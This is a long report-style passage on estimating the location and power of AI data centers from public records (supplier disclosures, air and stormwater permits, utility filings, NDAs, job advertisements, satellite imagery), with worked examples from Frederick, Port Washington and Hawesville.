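Invoices are more exact than HS codes, which would identify a server only as a "computer". The $92 million server sale by Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, came to light through records from China's tax authority. The invoices listed 276 machines from Super Micro, by model number, and 32 from Dell. But the buyer was Sharetronic's own subsidiary in Shenzhen, and it remained unclear which chips were inside and who had first supplied the machines. Most countries keep tax invoices confidential, so outsiders can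 rarely count on finding them.

Governments might get better access than reporters do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how countries could check that others are keeping to agreed rules on large-scale AI, including by verifying that nobody has a hidden AI data center or a large undeclared collection of chips. Its main proposals rely on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. It treats open-source information as a less robust supplement, and public supplier disclosures are a form of open-source information.

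An agreement could make such disclosures more useful by requiring manufacturers to report every large sale. Inspectors would then compare the equipment sold with the equipment at declared sites. Suppose manufacturers reported selling 800 coolant distribution units of 1.35 MW to buyers in one country, and inspectors could find only 725. The missing 75 could cool a 100 MW site. But they might also be in storage or kept as spares, so the discrepancy would justify further questions without proving a violation.

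The comparison works best for equipment with few makers and few other uses. AI chips fit this description well and coolant distribution units fairly well, but transformers have too many other buyers. The comparison also depends on nearly every manufacturer reporting honestly. Baker and colleagues want methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation, and reports from factories the state controls would not meet that standard.

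## What do building, environmental and utility records disclose?

Local records identify a site by its address, unlike customs records, which name a buyer but not the site. It is often harder to find out which company is building there and what for. Almost every conversion needs several approvals from local and state offices. The air permit is the most useful for estimating size because it usually lists every backup generator.

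### The usual order

| Stage | Who issues or keeps the record | What it usually states | Normally online? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land sale | County recorder | Buyer's legal name, boundaries, sometimes the price | Index yes, full deed often for a fee |
| Zoning or site plan | City or county planning board | Proposed use, building outlines, roads, noise studies | Yes, in meeting papers |
| Demolition | City or county building department | Structures to remove, contractor | Often |
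| Cleanup | State environmental agency | Contaminants, limits on digging, developer's name | Often, but scattered |
| Stormwater | State environmental agency | Acres of ground disturbed, site map, start date | Usually |
| Floodplain | City or county | Ground levels, fill, flood protection | Sometimes |
| Water | State agency for withdrawals, city or utility for connections | Maximum gallons per day, pipe sizes | State permits usually, city agreements less often |
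| Building and electrical work | City or county building department | Contractor, floor area, declared cost, size of the electrical service | Summary often, drawings seldom |
| Air permit | State or regional air agency | Number, size and often model of the generators, fuel limits | Usually |
| Occupancy | City or county building department | Which building may open, when and for what use | Often only on request |

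Disclosure practices vary within every row of the table. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that some construction records never become public because state and local laws differ. An analyst can request many of the others under state public-records laws, though a request may take weeks or months.

Occupancy records can sometimes reveal where a data center is. When Microsoft announced an AI data center in Fayetteville, Georgia, in 2025, it declined to give the exact location. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reports that the newspaper learned through a records request that only one suitable site in the city had permission for data center occupancy. The site was inside a 615-acre campus that the developer QTS was building.

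The stages often overlap. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the developer Vantage is building a $15 billion AI campus that OpenAI and Oracle will use. *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*, a page kept by the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, dates the first stormwater application to August 22, 2025, and the air permit applications to a week later. Plans for the water main and sewer followed in September, and the state granted stormwater coverage on December 11. In April 2026 construction was well under way, though the department had not yet decided on the air permits, according to Levens (2026), *Critics fume over diesel generator health concerns at AI data center*. The stormwater permit was therefore a better guide than the air permits to when digging would start.

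Air permits may come even later in future projects. In May 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a new definition of when construction begins, which would affect how much a developer may build before it has a permit.

### One smelter, many names

The former Eastalco aluminum smelter near Frederick, Maryland, has an unusually full set of public records. Nature Forward's *Quantum Frederick, Frederick County, MD* reports that cyanide and fluoride were found in its groundwater in 1983 and that the company signed a cleanup order in 1992. BLDUP's *Former Eastalco Site Update 06/29/21* (2021) reports that Alcoa later closed the plant, cleared the buildings and graded the land. Alcoa then sold the 2,100 acres to the data center developer Quantum Loophole and a real estate fund for a reported $100 million. Because the demolition came before the sale, its records would be in Alcoa's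 name.

Because of its old contamination, the site still generates records that a data center on farmland would not have. A covenant with the state restricts part of the land, so the developer needed approval for works as small as a pump station. The Maryland Department of the Environment (2023) gave that approval in a letter to Quantum's chief technology officer. After an inspection in March 2025, the Maryland Department of the Environment (2025) wrote to Catellus, which had taken over management of the site, to check that it was complying with the restrictions.

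A search for one name or address can easily miss some of these records. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Frederick Data Center Sampling/Reports* notes that the same location appears as Eastalco, Quantum Maryland, Quantum Frederick, Aligned and Rowan Bauxite. Aligned, a data center company, uses the smelter's old street address in its air permit. Amazon's four buildings are at 3250 Digital Drive, so a search for the smelter's address would find Aligned's generators but miss Amazon's.

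### Why air permits list the generators

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. US regulators classify a site by its potential to emit, the most it could release in a year under its permit limits. Without such limits, dozens of large diesel generators would make a data center a "major source", which requires a much longer review. The operator therefore accepts caps on fuel, running hours or total emissions that keep the site below the threshold, and regulators call it a synthetic minor source. Data centers typically get their permits this way, according to *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* (2026), a guide from the law firm Williams Mullen.

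To set the caps, the agency has to know the number and size of the engines and how much each one pollutes, so the permit can reveal a lot about a building whose owner discloses very little.

The application file may contain more detail than the permit itself. Maryland Department of the Environment's *Permit-to-Construct Conditions* for Aligned lists a zoning approval, a noise study and generator manuals among the documents the department received. In other applications, Epoch AI has found blueprints and the planned number of buildings. But the file may not cover fuel tanks, because Maryland exempts diesel storage from air permits and handles it in a separate program. The state releases records of how the generators have run only on request, according to Maryland Department of the Environment's *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application Submitted by Aligned Data Centers*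 (2025).

### From generators to megawatts

Amazon applied for its permit at the smelter site in October 2024, and the state issued it in March 2026. The list of engines is in Maryland Department of the Environment's *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application Submitted by Amazon Data Services, Inc* (2026). It has 92 generators of 2,750 kW, six of 750 kW and one of 250 kW:

92 × 2.75 MW + 6 × 0.75 MW + 1 × 0.25 MW ≈ 258 MW

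Some of these are spares. A member of the public asked how many would run in a complete power failure, and Amazon replied that 91 would, once all four buildings were full. The other eight, two large units at each building, are there in case a generator fails:

258 MW − 8 × 2.75 MW = 236 MW

If the generators can carry the whole site, 236 MW is an upper limit on facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, Epoch AI's default for companies such as Amazon, that leaves about 196 MW of IT power. But designers seldom plan to run every generator at its full rating. If Amazon planned for 85%, facility power would be about 200 MW and IT power about 167 MW. Mistakenly counting the spare generators at full rating would raise the IT estimate to 215 MW.

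The same method gives a larger figure for Aligned's site next door, where 168 generators of 3 MW and four of 1 MW total 508 MW before allowing for any spares. Neither list of generators shows whether the servers will run AI.

The fuel limits are a much poorer guide to size. Amazon is allowed to burn 421,483 gallons a year when its exhaust catalysts are hot enough to work, and another 130,672 gallons when they aren't. At a typical 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, the total would run the site for about 33 hours. Aligned has almost twice the generator capacity but a lower fuel limit, because both companies have to stay under the same cap of 25 tons of nitrogen oxides.

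Reported emissions also don't show how busy a data center's servers are. An Amazon campus in Virginia with 117 generators emitted 21.7 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2022, 8.2 tons in 2023 and 11.3 tons in 2024. Generator tests and power failures cause those changes, so the servers could have been equally busy in all three years.

The Maryland document also identifies the transmission line that will supply Amazon, which failed only once between 2019 and 2024, for less than a minute. A poor local grid is therefore a less likely reason for the 258 MW of diesel generators. Amazon evidently installs generators on this scale as a matter of policy.

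### Why backup can fall far short

The generators in Abilene's permit cover only about a fifth of the site's IT power, and Epoch AI finds such shortfalls increasingly common at the largest AI sites. Port Washington clearly has one too. Vantage applied for 45 generators there with a combined capacity of 87 MW, which would imply about 73 MW of IT power by the method above.

The campus's $15 billion price suggests a much larger capacity than the generator list does. Epoch AI puts construction cost at $12 million per megawatt of IT power, or $38 million with servers and networks. If the $15 billion includes the servers, the campus would have about 395 MW of IT power, and the generators would cover 22% of it. If it covers only construction, the campus would have about 1,250 MW, and the generators would cover 7%. An estimate of capacity based on the generator list would therefore be 5 to 17 times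 too low.

Microsoft chose its Fayetteville site for the reliable grid supply and does not back up the AI chips there with on-site generation or UPS batteries. It expects 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of interruption a year. An air permit for such a site might list generators only for the network, storage and safety systems. An outsider can therefore use a generator list to estimate a rough minimum size for an AI site, but needs other evidence, such as the cooling equipment, to estimate a maximum.

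A developer may follow different practices at different sites, so analysts can't assume that one permit will predict the next. In Nevada, Vantage applied for 88 identical main generators, nearly twice as many as at Port Washington, according to the Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *Director's Review and Preliminary Determination of Permit Issuance* (2025).

Adding up several permits can also introduce errors, because a single permit may cover a whole campus or only part of it. Under guidance from Virginia DEQ (2025), the state's environmental agency, neighboring data centers may count as one source of pollution with one permit, or as several sources with a permit each.

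Statewide totals avoid that problem but don't separate AI from other computing. Loyd (2026), an air quality manager for Oregon, counts 2,482 large generators at the state's 39 data center campuses, totaling 6,328 MW, up from 135 MW in 2012. The average campus now has about 162 MW of backup capacity, but many campuses run ordinary cloud services.

### Three permits with different gaps

NYDIG, the bitcoin company that plans to buy Alcoa's Massena site, also has a site in North Dakota's oil and gas region. The North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality's 2026 draft *Air Pollution Control Permit to Construct* describes it as a source of "Electrical Power Generation and Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services". It gives the site's coordinates and lists a 13.3 MW gas turbine and a gas engine of about 1.9 MW, which are the main power supply for a set of data centers there. Their combined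 capacity of about 15 MW is a good estimate of the most the site can draw without a grid connection.

The draft permit does not specify what the computers do, and "data processing" can mean bitcoin mining, web hosting or AI. The only emergency generator is a diesel unit of about 1.1 MW. Such limited backup is consistent with mining, but AI sites can have little backup too. Mining is the most likely use because of NYDIG's commitment to bitcoin, though that evidence comes from outside the permit. The application was partly a correction, because the equipment at the site differed from what the state had approved earlier.

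A notice from the Tennessee Division of Air Pollution Control has almost the opposite gap, since it makes the owner obvious but not the size. Most readers wouldn't recognize the applicant, Woolhawk LLC, but its mailing address is Meta's headquarters, 1 Hacker Way in Menlo Park, California, and the site's address is One Meta Loop in Gallatin. The notice covers two new generators that will join an "existing inventory", but gives neither their capacity nor the number already there. It does give the facility's identification numbers, which can be used to find the earlier permits.

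The Ridgeline project in Tucker County, West Virginia, has a permit only for a power plant. West Virginia DEP's *Permit R13-3713* (2025) calls it a "Turbine Power Facility" and lists it under the industry code for fossil fuel power generation. The state's review found that the application did not include data center operations or identify the user of the electricity, according to EconoTimes' *West Virginia Permit Covers Turbine Plant, Not Data Center Operations*. A state appeals board upheld the permit in February 2026. The developer, Fundamental Data, describes Ridgeline elsewhere as a project for AI and cloud computing, but told state officials in June 2026 that it was still conceptual.

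Fundamental Data's *45CSR13 Permit Application* (2025) also withholds the turbine arrangement as a trade secret, so readers can't add up the turbines' capacity as they can at Frederick. They can make a rough estimate from the backup fuel storage, since the permit allows three tanks that each hold 10 million gallons of diesel. If a gallon yields about 15 kWh, full tanks would run a 100 MW plant for about six months. Few operators would store that much, so the plant is probably several times larger.

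The public process didn't fill these gaps. The state received 1,605 written comments, many generated by an online program, according to West Virginia DEP's *Final Determination*. The state's changes to the permit dealt with pollution, such as new limits on formaldehyde, because an air agency has no power to demand the name of a power plant's customer.

Industry codes are also a poor way to search for such projects. West Virginia DEP's *Engineering Evaluation / Fact Sheet* for the Adams Fork Data Center Energy Campus uses the same power generation code as Ridgeline, so a search of the state's files for the data processing code would miss both. Such a search can also miss gas turbines that power an AI site directly, like xAI's near Memphis, if their permit is separate from the data center's.

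### Power contracts and securities filings

In many states, a utility's special contract with a large customer needs approval from the utility commission, which regulates electricity prices. The filing may give the customer's name, the start date and the maximum load, although the public copy often omits the price and sometimes the megawatts. Where such a filing exists, as it does for Hawesville's power supply, it can show the facility's power more directly than any count of generators.

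New power lines create another set of records. At Port Washington, the transmission company had to apply to Wisconsin's utility commission for the lines to the campus, and anyone can read that case online. The case is a useful check on this site because the site's generators cover so little of its load.

Special contracts may become less common as states write standard rules for data centers. A Delaware law signed in August 2026 requires the utility Delmarva Power to create a separate rate for very large data centers, according to WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation* (2026). Anyone can look up a published rate, but customers who pay it may not need their own contracts, so the commission's files could contain less about each site.

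Securities filings are most informative about small companies. US rules require a listed company to report an important new contract within four business days. For a former bitcoin miner, one AI lease can be worth more than the rest of the business, so the filing may give the site, the tenant, the capacity in megawatts and the length of the lease. TeraWulf's filings on Hawesville are an example. For Amazon, a 200 MW building is a routine purchase that it has no duty to report separately.

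Filings also tend to give more detail about money than about sites. In September 2026, Nscale, which rents out AI computing, put potential payments under four contracts at up to about $44.6 billion, EconoTimes reports. The payments depend on delivery and service availability. The total indicates the scale of the business but can't be assigned to one building without more detail.

### Records that an old industrial site may lack

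A conversion can produce fewer new records than a data center on farmland. If the land already has heavy-industrial zoning and the local code allows data centers there, the developer needs no rezoning, so there is no public rezoning hearing. The first municipal document is then a site plan or a building permit. Local governments can change this, as Massena's proposed data center law would.

| Existing feature of the site | Record that may be missing | Record that usually remains |
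|---|---|---|
| Owner stays the same, as at many bitcoin mines | Deed of sale | Building and electrical permits |
| Industrial zoning | Rezoning application and hearing | Site plan, if the buildings change |
| High-voltage line and substation | Utility commission case for a new line | Electrical permit, grid operator's file if the load grows |
| Valid water permit | New withdrawal application | Transfer of the old permit |
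| Old building kept | Demolition permit, often the stormwater permit | Building permit for the interior |
| Generators already permitted | New air permit | Notice or amendment if the engines change |

The stormwater row is based on a federal threshold that normally requires a construction permit only where work disturbs at least one acre of ground. Installing new chillers on a concrete yard may not disturb that much.

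Air permits have a similar limit because they cover engines but not computers. North Dakota's draft permit for NYDIG allows the company to replace an engine with a similar one and notify the state within ten days. Replacing mining machines with AI servers would not change the emissions, so the air permit file would not show the switch. But most miners that convert to AI add at least some generators, which do need approval.

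State legislatures can also remove a record for a whole class of projects. Maryland's utility commission refused to exempt Aligned's 168 generators from the certificate it requires of power plants, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Maryland denies Aligned Data Centers exemption for 168 diesel gens*. A 2024 state law then exempted backup generators, and Aligned's air permit file now holds only a statement that the certificate does not apply. West Virginia's H.B. 2014, passed in 2025, bars counties and towns from applying their own zoning, noise and lighting rules to state-certified data centers. Those projects would leave no local zoning file, although they would still need state permits.

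For smelters and mills, cleanup files partly make up for this. A bitcoin mine converted by the same owner, on the same land and in the same sheds, involves no rezoning or cleanup, so it is probably the hardest of the three types of site to follow in local records.

### Confidentiality agreements

Developers often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to discuss a project. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities (81%) with an existing, approved or proposed data center had an NDA, according to *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* by the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against NDAs. The count comes from Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby in the Virginia Mercury. It covers localities rather than projects, so the share of projects under an NDA could be lower.

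Nondisclosure agreements covered four of Wisconsin's seven major data centers, and some officials knew of the plans more than a year before the public did, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). In *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals*, Hawkins (2026) reports that the agreements in Boyce, Louisiana, bound both local and state officials, and that the project surprised residents.

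Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* reports that developers argue the agreements help them comply with insider trading rules. That is a fair reason for a listed company to keep a large deal quiet for a few weeks before an announcement, but a weaker one for a year of silence about a building that needs public approval.

An NDA mostly matters early on, while a developer is choosing land and negotiating tax breaks. Once the developer applies for a permit, the application normally becomes a public record, though the applicant can ask to keep trade secrets out of it. In practice, then, the NDA delays disclosure. In Port Washington, the air permit application was filed shortly after the city signed its development agreement, so the main local decision had already been made by the time outsiders could count the generators.

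Lawsuits sometimes reveal information that agencies never published. A lawsuit over the Port Washington air permit quotes a text in which a Vantage representative told the mayor that a full environmental impact statement would "kill the project", according to Ozaukee Press' *Lawsuit filed over data center pollution permit*. The suit alleges that the state first planned to require the statement and then backed down. The state did publish a shorter environmental analysis.

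Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bans on these nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), but by late August 2026 only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure for data centers (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). One Delaware proposal, *Senate Bill 312* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would forbid state and local bodies from signing NDAs that keep the public from information about data centers of 100 MW or more. The hypothetical site, with 130 MW of facility power, would exceed that threshold, but a 60 MW converted mine would not.

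The Miami Herald reports that lawmakers removed a ban from Florida's new data center law after pressure from business groups. The law's other protections start at 50 MW. Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) notes that AI companies may still sign secret agreements with state agencies.

Two other states were still debating the question in the fall. A Pennsylvania senate committee approved a ban, according to NCPA's *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* (2026). News From The States' *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (2026) reports that North Dakota's bill covers all industrial projects and that Governor Kelly Armstrong considers it unnecessary. He objected that, under the bill, the state-owned bank could promise confidentiality to a farm applying for a loan but not to an ethanol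 plant. An amendment would let agencies keep protecting information that state law already treats as confidential.

### Ireland and China

Ireland keeps its records in fewer places than the United States. Each area's planning authority keeps a public register, and a national body, An Coimisiún Pleanála, hears appeals. Planning files are normally online and usually include drawings, and anyone can comment for a small fee. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, a list of the records behind a public tracker, also lists environmental licenses and publications from the grid operator and the energy regulator.

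In Ireland, a significant change in how a building is used generally needs planning permission even if the outside stays the same, so an old industrial permission is less likely to cover a data center. Sites that can burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more, measured as heat, also need a license from the Irish Environmental Protection Agency. A diesel generator turns about 40% of the fuel's heat into electricity, so around 20 MW of generators is enough to reach the threshold. Full backup for the hypothetical site would be six times the threshold.

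The European Union also requires data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their size and energy use. Only totals are public in the central database, so readers can use it to track the growth of a country's data center industry but not to identify a converted site.

China's records are organized around central approval of investment and energy use. A developer registers the project with the local planning authorities, and a large electricity user needs an energy review before construction. Some provinces post the decisions, which may name the company and give its expected annual consumption. Using 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, for example, means drawing an average of 100 MW. An environmental assessment, if the project needs one, may list the diesel generators much as an American air permit does.

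State-owned companies in China also publish tenders for equipment and construction. These can be more specific than a US building permit, because suppliers have to know how many servers or chillers to offer. Private companies have less need to publish them. Provinces differ in what they post and for how long, some official websites don't load from abroad, and officials can refuse a request for information on grounds of state security or social stability. In China, an outsider is less likely to find a file as complete as Frederick's, which includes residents' questions and the company's answers.

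## What does hiring reveal?

Building a converted site takes roughly ten times as many people as running it. The builders mostly work for contractors and leave when the job ends. The permanent operating staff is small enough that a dozen or so job advertisements could fill every post. Those advertisements sometimes name cooling equipment that no air permit would list, but the job locations they give are often unreliable.

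### Who builds the site and who runs it

Demolition crews and equipment operators usually come first, followed by steelworkers, electricians and pipefitters. The electricians install the switchgear, cables and batteries, and the pipefitters join the pipes that carry the cooling liquid. Commissioning engineers test the finished systems, for example by cutting the power to check that the batteries and generators take over.

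The operating staff include facility operators, who watch the power and cooling around the clock, and maintenance technicians, who service pumps, breakers and generators. IT technicians replace failed servers and cables.

According to Classet, a hiring-software company, Virginia's legislative auditors found that a typical data center building has about 1,500 workers on site at the peak of construction and about 50 full-time staff afterwards, roughly half of them contractors. That is a ratio of 30 to one. Across Georgia, the ratio was closer to five to one in 2025, when the state counted 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 permanent ones. The statewide ratio is probably lower because permanent jobs accumulate from year to year while construction jobs end.

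### The staffing plan at Hawesville

TeraWulf expects 800 to 1,000 full-time construction jobs at the former Kentucky smelter, followed by 95 permanent jobs on its own staff. The permanent staff would include 40 operators, 16 relief operators, 15 maintenance technicians, seven IT technicians, five facilities workers and four security staff. The other eight would be supervisors, an engineer and administrative staff.

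Keeping one position filled around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so 40 operators would put nine or ten on duty at any time. The relief operators presumably cover holidays and sickness.

Anthropic, the AI company with a 20-year lease on the site, will add its own employees. TeraWulf expects Anthropic to need up to as many people as TeraWulf does, which would bring the total to up to about 190. The smelter's closure eliminated more than 600 jobs, so the data center would replace less than a third of them while drawing the same 482 MW.

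Only seven of TeraWulf's 95 posts are in IT. Anthropic, the tenant, will probably employ most of the people who work on the AI servers, so its job advertisements could be more informative about AI than the developer's.

TeraWulf made these forecasts while seeking approval for its power contract, but it based them on its Lake Mariner site, where it has filled more than 1,000 construction and skilled jobs and expects just over 100 permanent ones. Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana* gives similar figures for the first phase of another AI campus, with about 1,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 75 permanent jobs.

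Headcount is a poor guide to a site's power load. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, by the economists Bahar and Wright (2026), puts the typical operating staff of a large cloud or AI campus at 50 to 200 people and its load at 100 to 500 MW. The labor-data company Lightcast gives a wider range of 50 to 400 permanent employees. A staff of 95 could therefore belong to a site much smaller than Hawesville.

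The list of jobs became public through a utility case, not through recruitment. Staff at Kentucky's utility commission asked for every job title, the number of posts and the expected salaries. The power supplier, Big Rivers Electric Corporation, passed the question to TeraWulf, whose answer in *Response to Commission Staff's Second Request for Information* (2026) gives the titles and numbers but no salaries.

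### When the recruiting happens

A developer needs planners before builders. Amazon's *Pre-Construction Manager, AMER Central Data Center Construction* advertises a job on a nationwide team that plans new sites. Amazon's *Manager of Construction, Data Center Construction, AWS* covers the next stage, from the start of construction until the operating staff take over. Contractors recruit most of the electricians and pipefitters during that stage, and commissioning engineers are busiest toward its end.

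Operators have to learn the equipment before the servers draw much power. TeraWulf told the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) that it planned to start increasing the load at Hawesville in September 2027. Most job ads for operators will therefore probably appear in the first half of 2027, long after demolition began.

Training programs can be an earlier sign of a conversion. TeraWulf met with the local community college five days after announcing that it had bought the smelter, and within another four days they were sharing a draft industrial, mechanical and electrical curriculum. A hiring event that month drew about 60 people. The public already knew about this project, but elsewhere a new course in data center operations at a rural college could be a useful hint of an unannounced one.

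Job advertisements can also appear after a project has been announced. SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network, reported that Amazon was advertising for construction managers, engineers and control technicians in Madison County a month after the state legislature cleared the way for its data centers there.

Some senior jobs may never be advertised. LVI Associates (2025), a recruitment firm, says companies hire experienced project managers and commissioning engineers through referrals before posting the roles. The firm sells early access to candidates, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because these workers are scarce.

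### Which skills point to AI

The equipment listed in a job ad is much more informative than the job title. In August 2026, Beowulf Electricity and Data (2026) advertised for a mechanical engineer to work on TeraWulf's AI data centers. The duties covered liquid cooling, coolant distribution units, rear-door heat exchangers, chilled water plants and fan walls, a combination that is good evidence of dense servers.

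| Wording in an advertisement | What it suggests | Who else might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-to-chip cooling, coolant distribution units | Very dense servers, probably for AI | Scientific supercomputing centers |
| GPU clusters, InfiniBand (a fast network for linking servers) | Large-scale AI computing | Universities and national laboratories |
| Rear-door heat exchangers | Dense racks | Some ordinary data centers |
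| Chilled water, pumps, building controls | A large cooling plant | Hospitals, factories, ordinary data centers |
| Medium-voltage switchgear, backup batteries | A large electrical load | Factories, utilities, ordinary data centers |

The last two rows describe most of the jobs at a converted site. In Monster's *Controls Engineer* listing, for example, the employer asks for experience with data centers, central plants or industrial facilities. If the owner of a closed smelter advertised for such an engineer, the site might be reopening as a smelter rather than becoming a data center.

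Useful details about a site can also appear in job advertisements listed under a different place and employer. The Beowulf advertisement gives the location as West Palm Beach, Florida, although TeraWulf's projects are in other states, and the employer's name is not TeraWulf's. A search for jobs in Hawesville would miss it.

### Other public signs of recruitment

Contractors tend to announce large customers. In February 2026, EBI (2026), a company that maintains electrical equipment at power plants, announced that TeraWulf had chosen it for welding and medium-voltage work at Lake Mariner. The announcement also gives a planned capacity of 750 MW, so it reveals more than most job advertisements.

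Such notices can come late. *Fluor wins EPC contract on $4B Kentucky data center campus* (Obando, 2026) reported the main Hawesville building contract in November, when early construction was already under way. TeraWulf had introduced Fluor to local firms at an event in March.

Unions are another source for the construction phase. When a local electricians' or pipefitters' union runs short of members, it may publish a call for workers from elsewhere that lists the contractor, the number of workers needed and sometimes the site. These calls can disappear within days, and one that doesn't name the site may be for another of the contractor's projects in the area.

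State agencies sometimes promote jobs on a developer's behalf. Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Selects Louisiana for $12 Billion Data Center Campuses* includes a sign-up for news of jobs and hiring events, and the incentives include the state's workforce training program. Such promotion is good evidence that a project is real, but by then the state has already announced it.

Visa filings can give a more precise location. Before hiring a foreign professional on an H-1B visa, a US employer must file an application with the Department of Labor, which publishes the employer's name, the job title, the wage and the work address. H-1B jobs normally require a degree, so the filings might include a network engineer but almost never an electrician or a facility operator. A rural site with 95 staff might have no filings.

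Professional profiles can reveal projects that employers do not advertise. ClearanceJobs describes how a group called Transparency Toolkit searched LinkedIn for the names of known US surveillance programs. The group collected more than 27,000 résumés and found programs it had not heard of. The same method could work for data centers if employees name their site or project.

Fake accounts make counts of profiles less reliable. Krebs on Security reported in 2022 that someone had created many false profiles of security chiefs at large companies, and that other databases had copied them as genuine. A profile may also list the worker's home town instead of the site, a particular problem in this industry because so many jobs involve travel. The job site Indeed's Hiring Lab found that 26% of data center advertisements specify travel of up to 50%, compared with less than 1% of other advertisements.

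### Studies that used job advertisements

Researchers have used job advertisements to find regions where data centers are hiring. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that the share of US job advertisements with "data center" in the title or description rose from two in every 1,000 in 2023 to six in 2026. The ten largest technology companies posted 71% of these advertisements in 2026. Around Columbus, Ohio; Jackson, Mississippi; and Reno, Nevada, those companies' share of all local job advertisements rose from under 2% in mid-2025 to over 10% a year later.

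A jump of that size is a clear sign that large technology companies are expanding nearby, but the figure covers a whole metropolitan area and doesn't separate AI from cloud computing. The researchers acknowledge that the keyword also catches jobs that only mention data centers and misses data center jobs described in other words.

*What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) uses much finer data. Its 226 million US job advertisements, from the data company LinkUp, each include the employer, ZIP code, posting date and removal date. The paper compares advertisements close to 99 known data centers with those 25 to 50 km away, before and after each opening, excluding the data center operators' own advertisements.

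Within 5 km, job advertisements from other data center and cloud companies rose by 184% relative to the outer ring. That estimate is based on only 17 sites, and Bahar and Wright treat it as evidence of an increase rather than a precise figure. They found almost no such companies around the rural clusters in Quincy, Washington, and Prineville, Oregon. Many closed smelters are also in rural areas, so hiring by neighboring firms would probably do little to help find a conversion.

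The study also started from sites whose locations and opening dates were known. For their main paper, Bahar and Wright dated about 770 openings using the edit history of an online map, tax incentive records and the trade press, not job advertisements. They compared 11 of the map dates with Texas tax records, and nine were within two years of the dates in those records.

The closest example of using hiring to date a site's development is a chip factory. LinkUp's *Where AI is growing labor demand* shows job listings for TSMC's Arizona plant rising from almost none to more than 250 in about a year. But TSMC was recruiting under its own name, the plant's location was already public, and the plant needs far more permanent staff than a data center.

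There seems to be no published case of someone discovering an unknown data center from hiring data alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes existing data center maps as built from permits, news articles and other open sources. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* linked a little-known company in Piqua, Ohio, to Meta mainly through a Meta office address in a corporate filing.

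### Why counts of advertisements mislead

The number of advertisements can be far below the number of jobs. TeraWulf's 95 positions have only 13 job titles, so 13 advertisements could fill them all. Construction jobs are even harder to count. Cleared4Takeoff's *Data Centers and Workforce Readiness* reports that Lightcast found 24,721 unique advertisements worldwide for construction jobs that mentioned data centers between September 2025 and February 2026, fewer than the number of data center construction jobs counted in Georgia alone in 2025. One advertisement can fill many jobs, and contractors also hire through unions and referrals, or advertise for electricians without naming the project.

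Other advertisements inflate the count. A recruiter on Data Center Frontier advertises a construction manager's job in Reading, Pennsylvania, that is also available in Ashburn, Atlanta, Chicago and several other places. A job site might record it once for each city. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now develops AI data centers, has a standing listing on Jobs Radar for people who can't find a suitable vacancy, which isn't evidence of a particular project.

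Some advertisements are much more specific. IREN, another company that began in bitcoin mining, names itself and the town of Sweetwater, Texas, in its advertisement for a *Data Center Construction Manager*. An outsider who found it would know where to look for permits, though the job title would fit almost any data center.

Timing is also uncertain. *Employer Reputation and the Labor Market* (2023) reports that vacancies on the technology job board Dice lasted an average of 40 days. Someone who checked once every three months would see a 40-day advertisement less than half the time. Reporters writing for GIJN, an investigative journalism network, instead tracked when companies posted, removed and reposted jobs, and which details changed. Those records can show whether a vacancy is new or an old one reposted.

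The label "permanent" is weak evidence that a job is on the operating staff. Employers mark only about two in 1,000 data center job advertisements as temporary, compared with ten in 1,000 other job advertisements, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, even though much of the work is construction. The lab suggests that local incentive deals may encourage the label because they often require a set number of permanent jobs.

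Workers know much more about a site than can be learned from job advertisements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes interviewing people such as data center operators and cooling technicians to find undeclared sites. A pipefitter may not know which company will use the servers, but could describe liquid-cooling pipes that are not visible in satellite images.

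## What can satellites and aircraft see?

A large AI data center has so much equipment outdoors that a good photograph from above usually reveals it. Epoch AI can generally estimate a site's power from that equipment to within a factor of 1.4. Photographs are much less useful for finding a site nobody has mentioned, and they can't show which chips are inside. At an old smelter or mill, they also show a lot of equipment unrelated to servers.

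### What each resolution reveals

Resolution here means the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 m, one pixel covers 100 square meters. At 50 cm, 400 pixels cover the same area, and at 30 cm, about 1,100.

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites take free pictures at a resolution of 10 m or coarser and pass over the same place about every five days, according to *A Multi-tiered Human-in-the-loop Approach for Interactive School Mapping Using Earth Observation* (2025). The pictures can show cleared land, new roads and the roofs of large buildings, but not single machines. Trane's middle-sized chiller, 15.8 m long and 2.2 m wide, has about a third of the area of one pixel. The whole chiller yard of the hypothetical 100 MW site would cover 57 to 85 pixels, enough to show that something new is there but not what it is.

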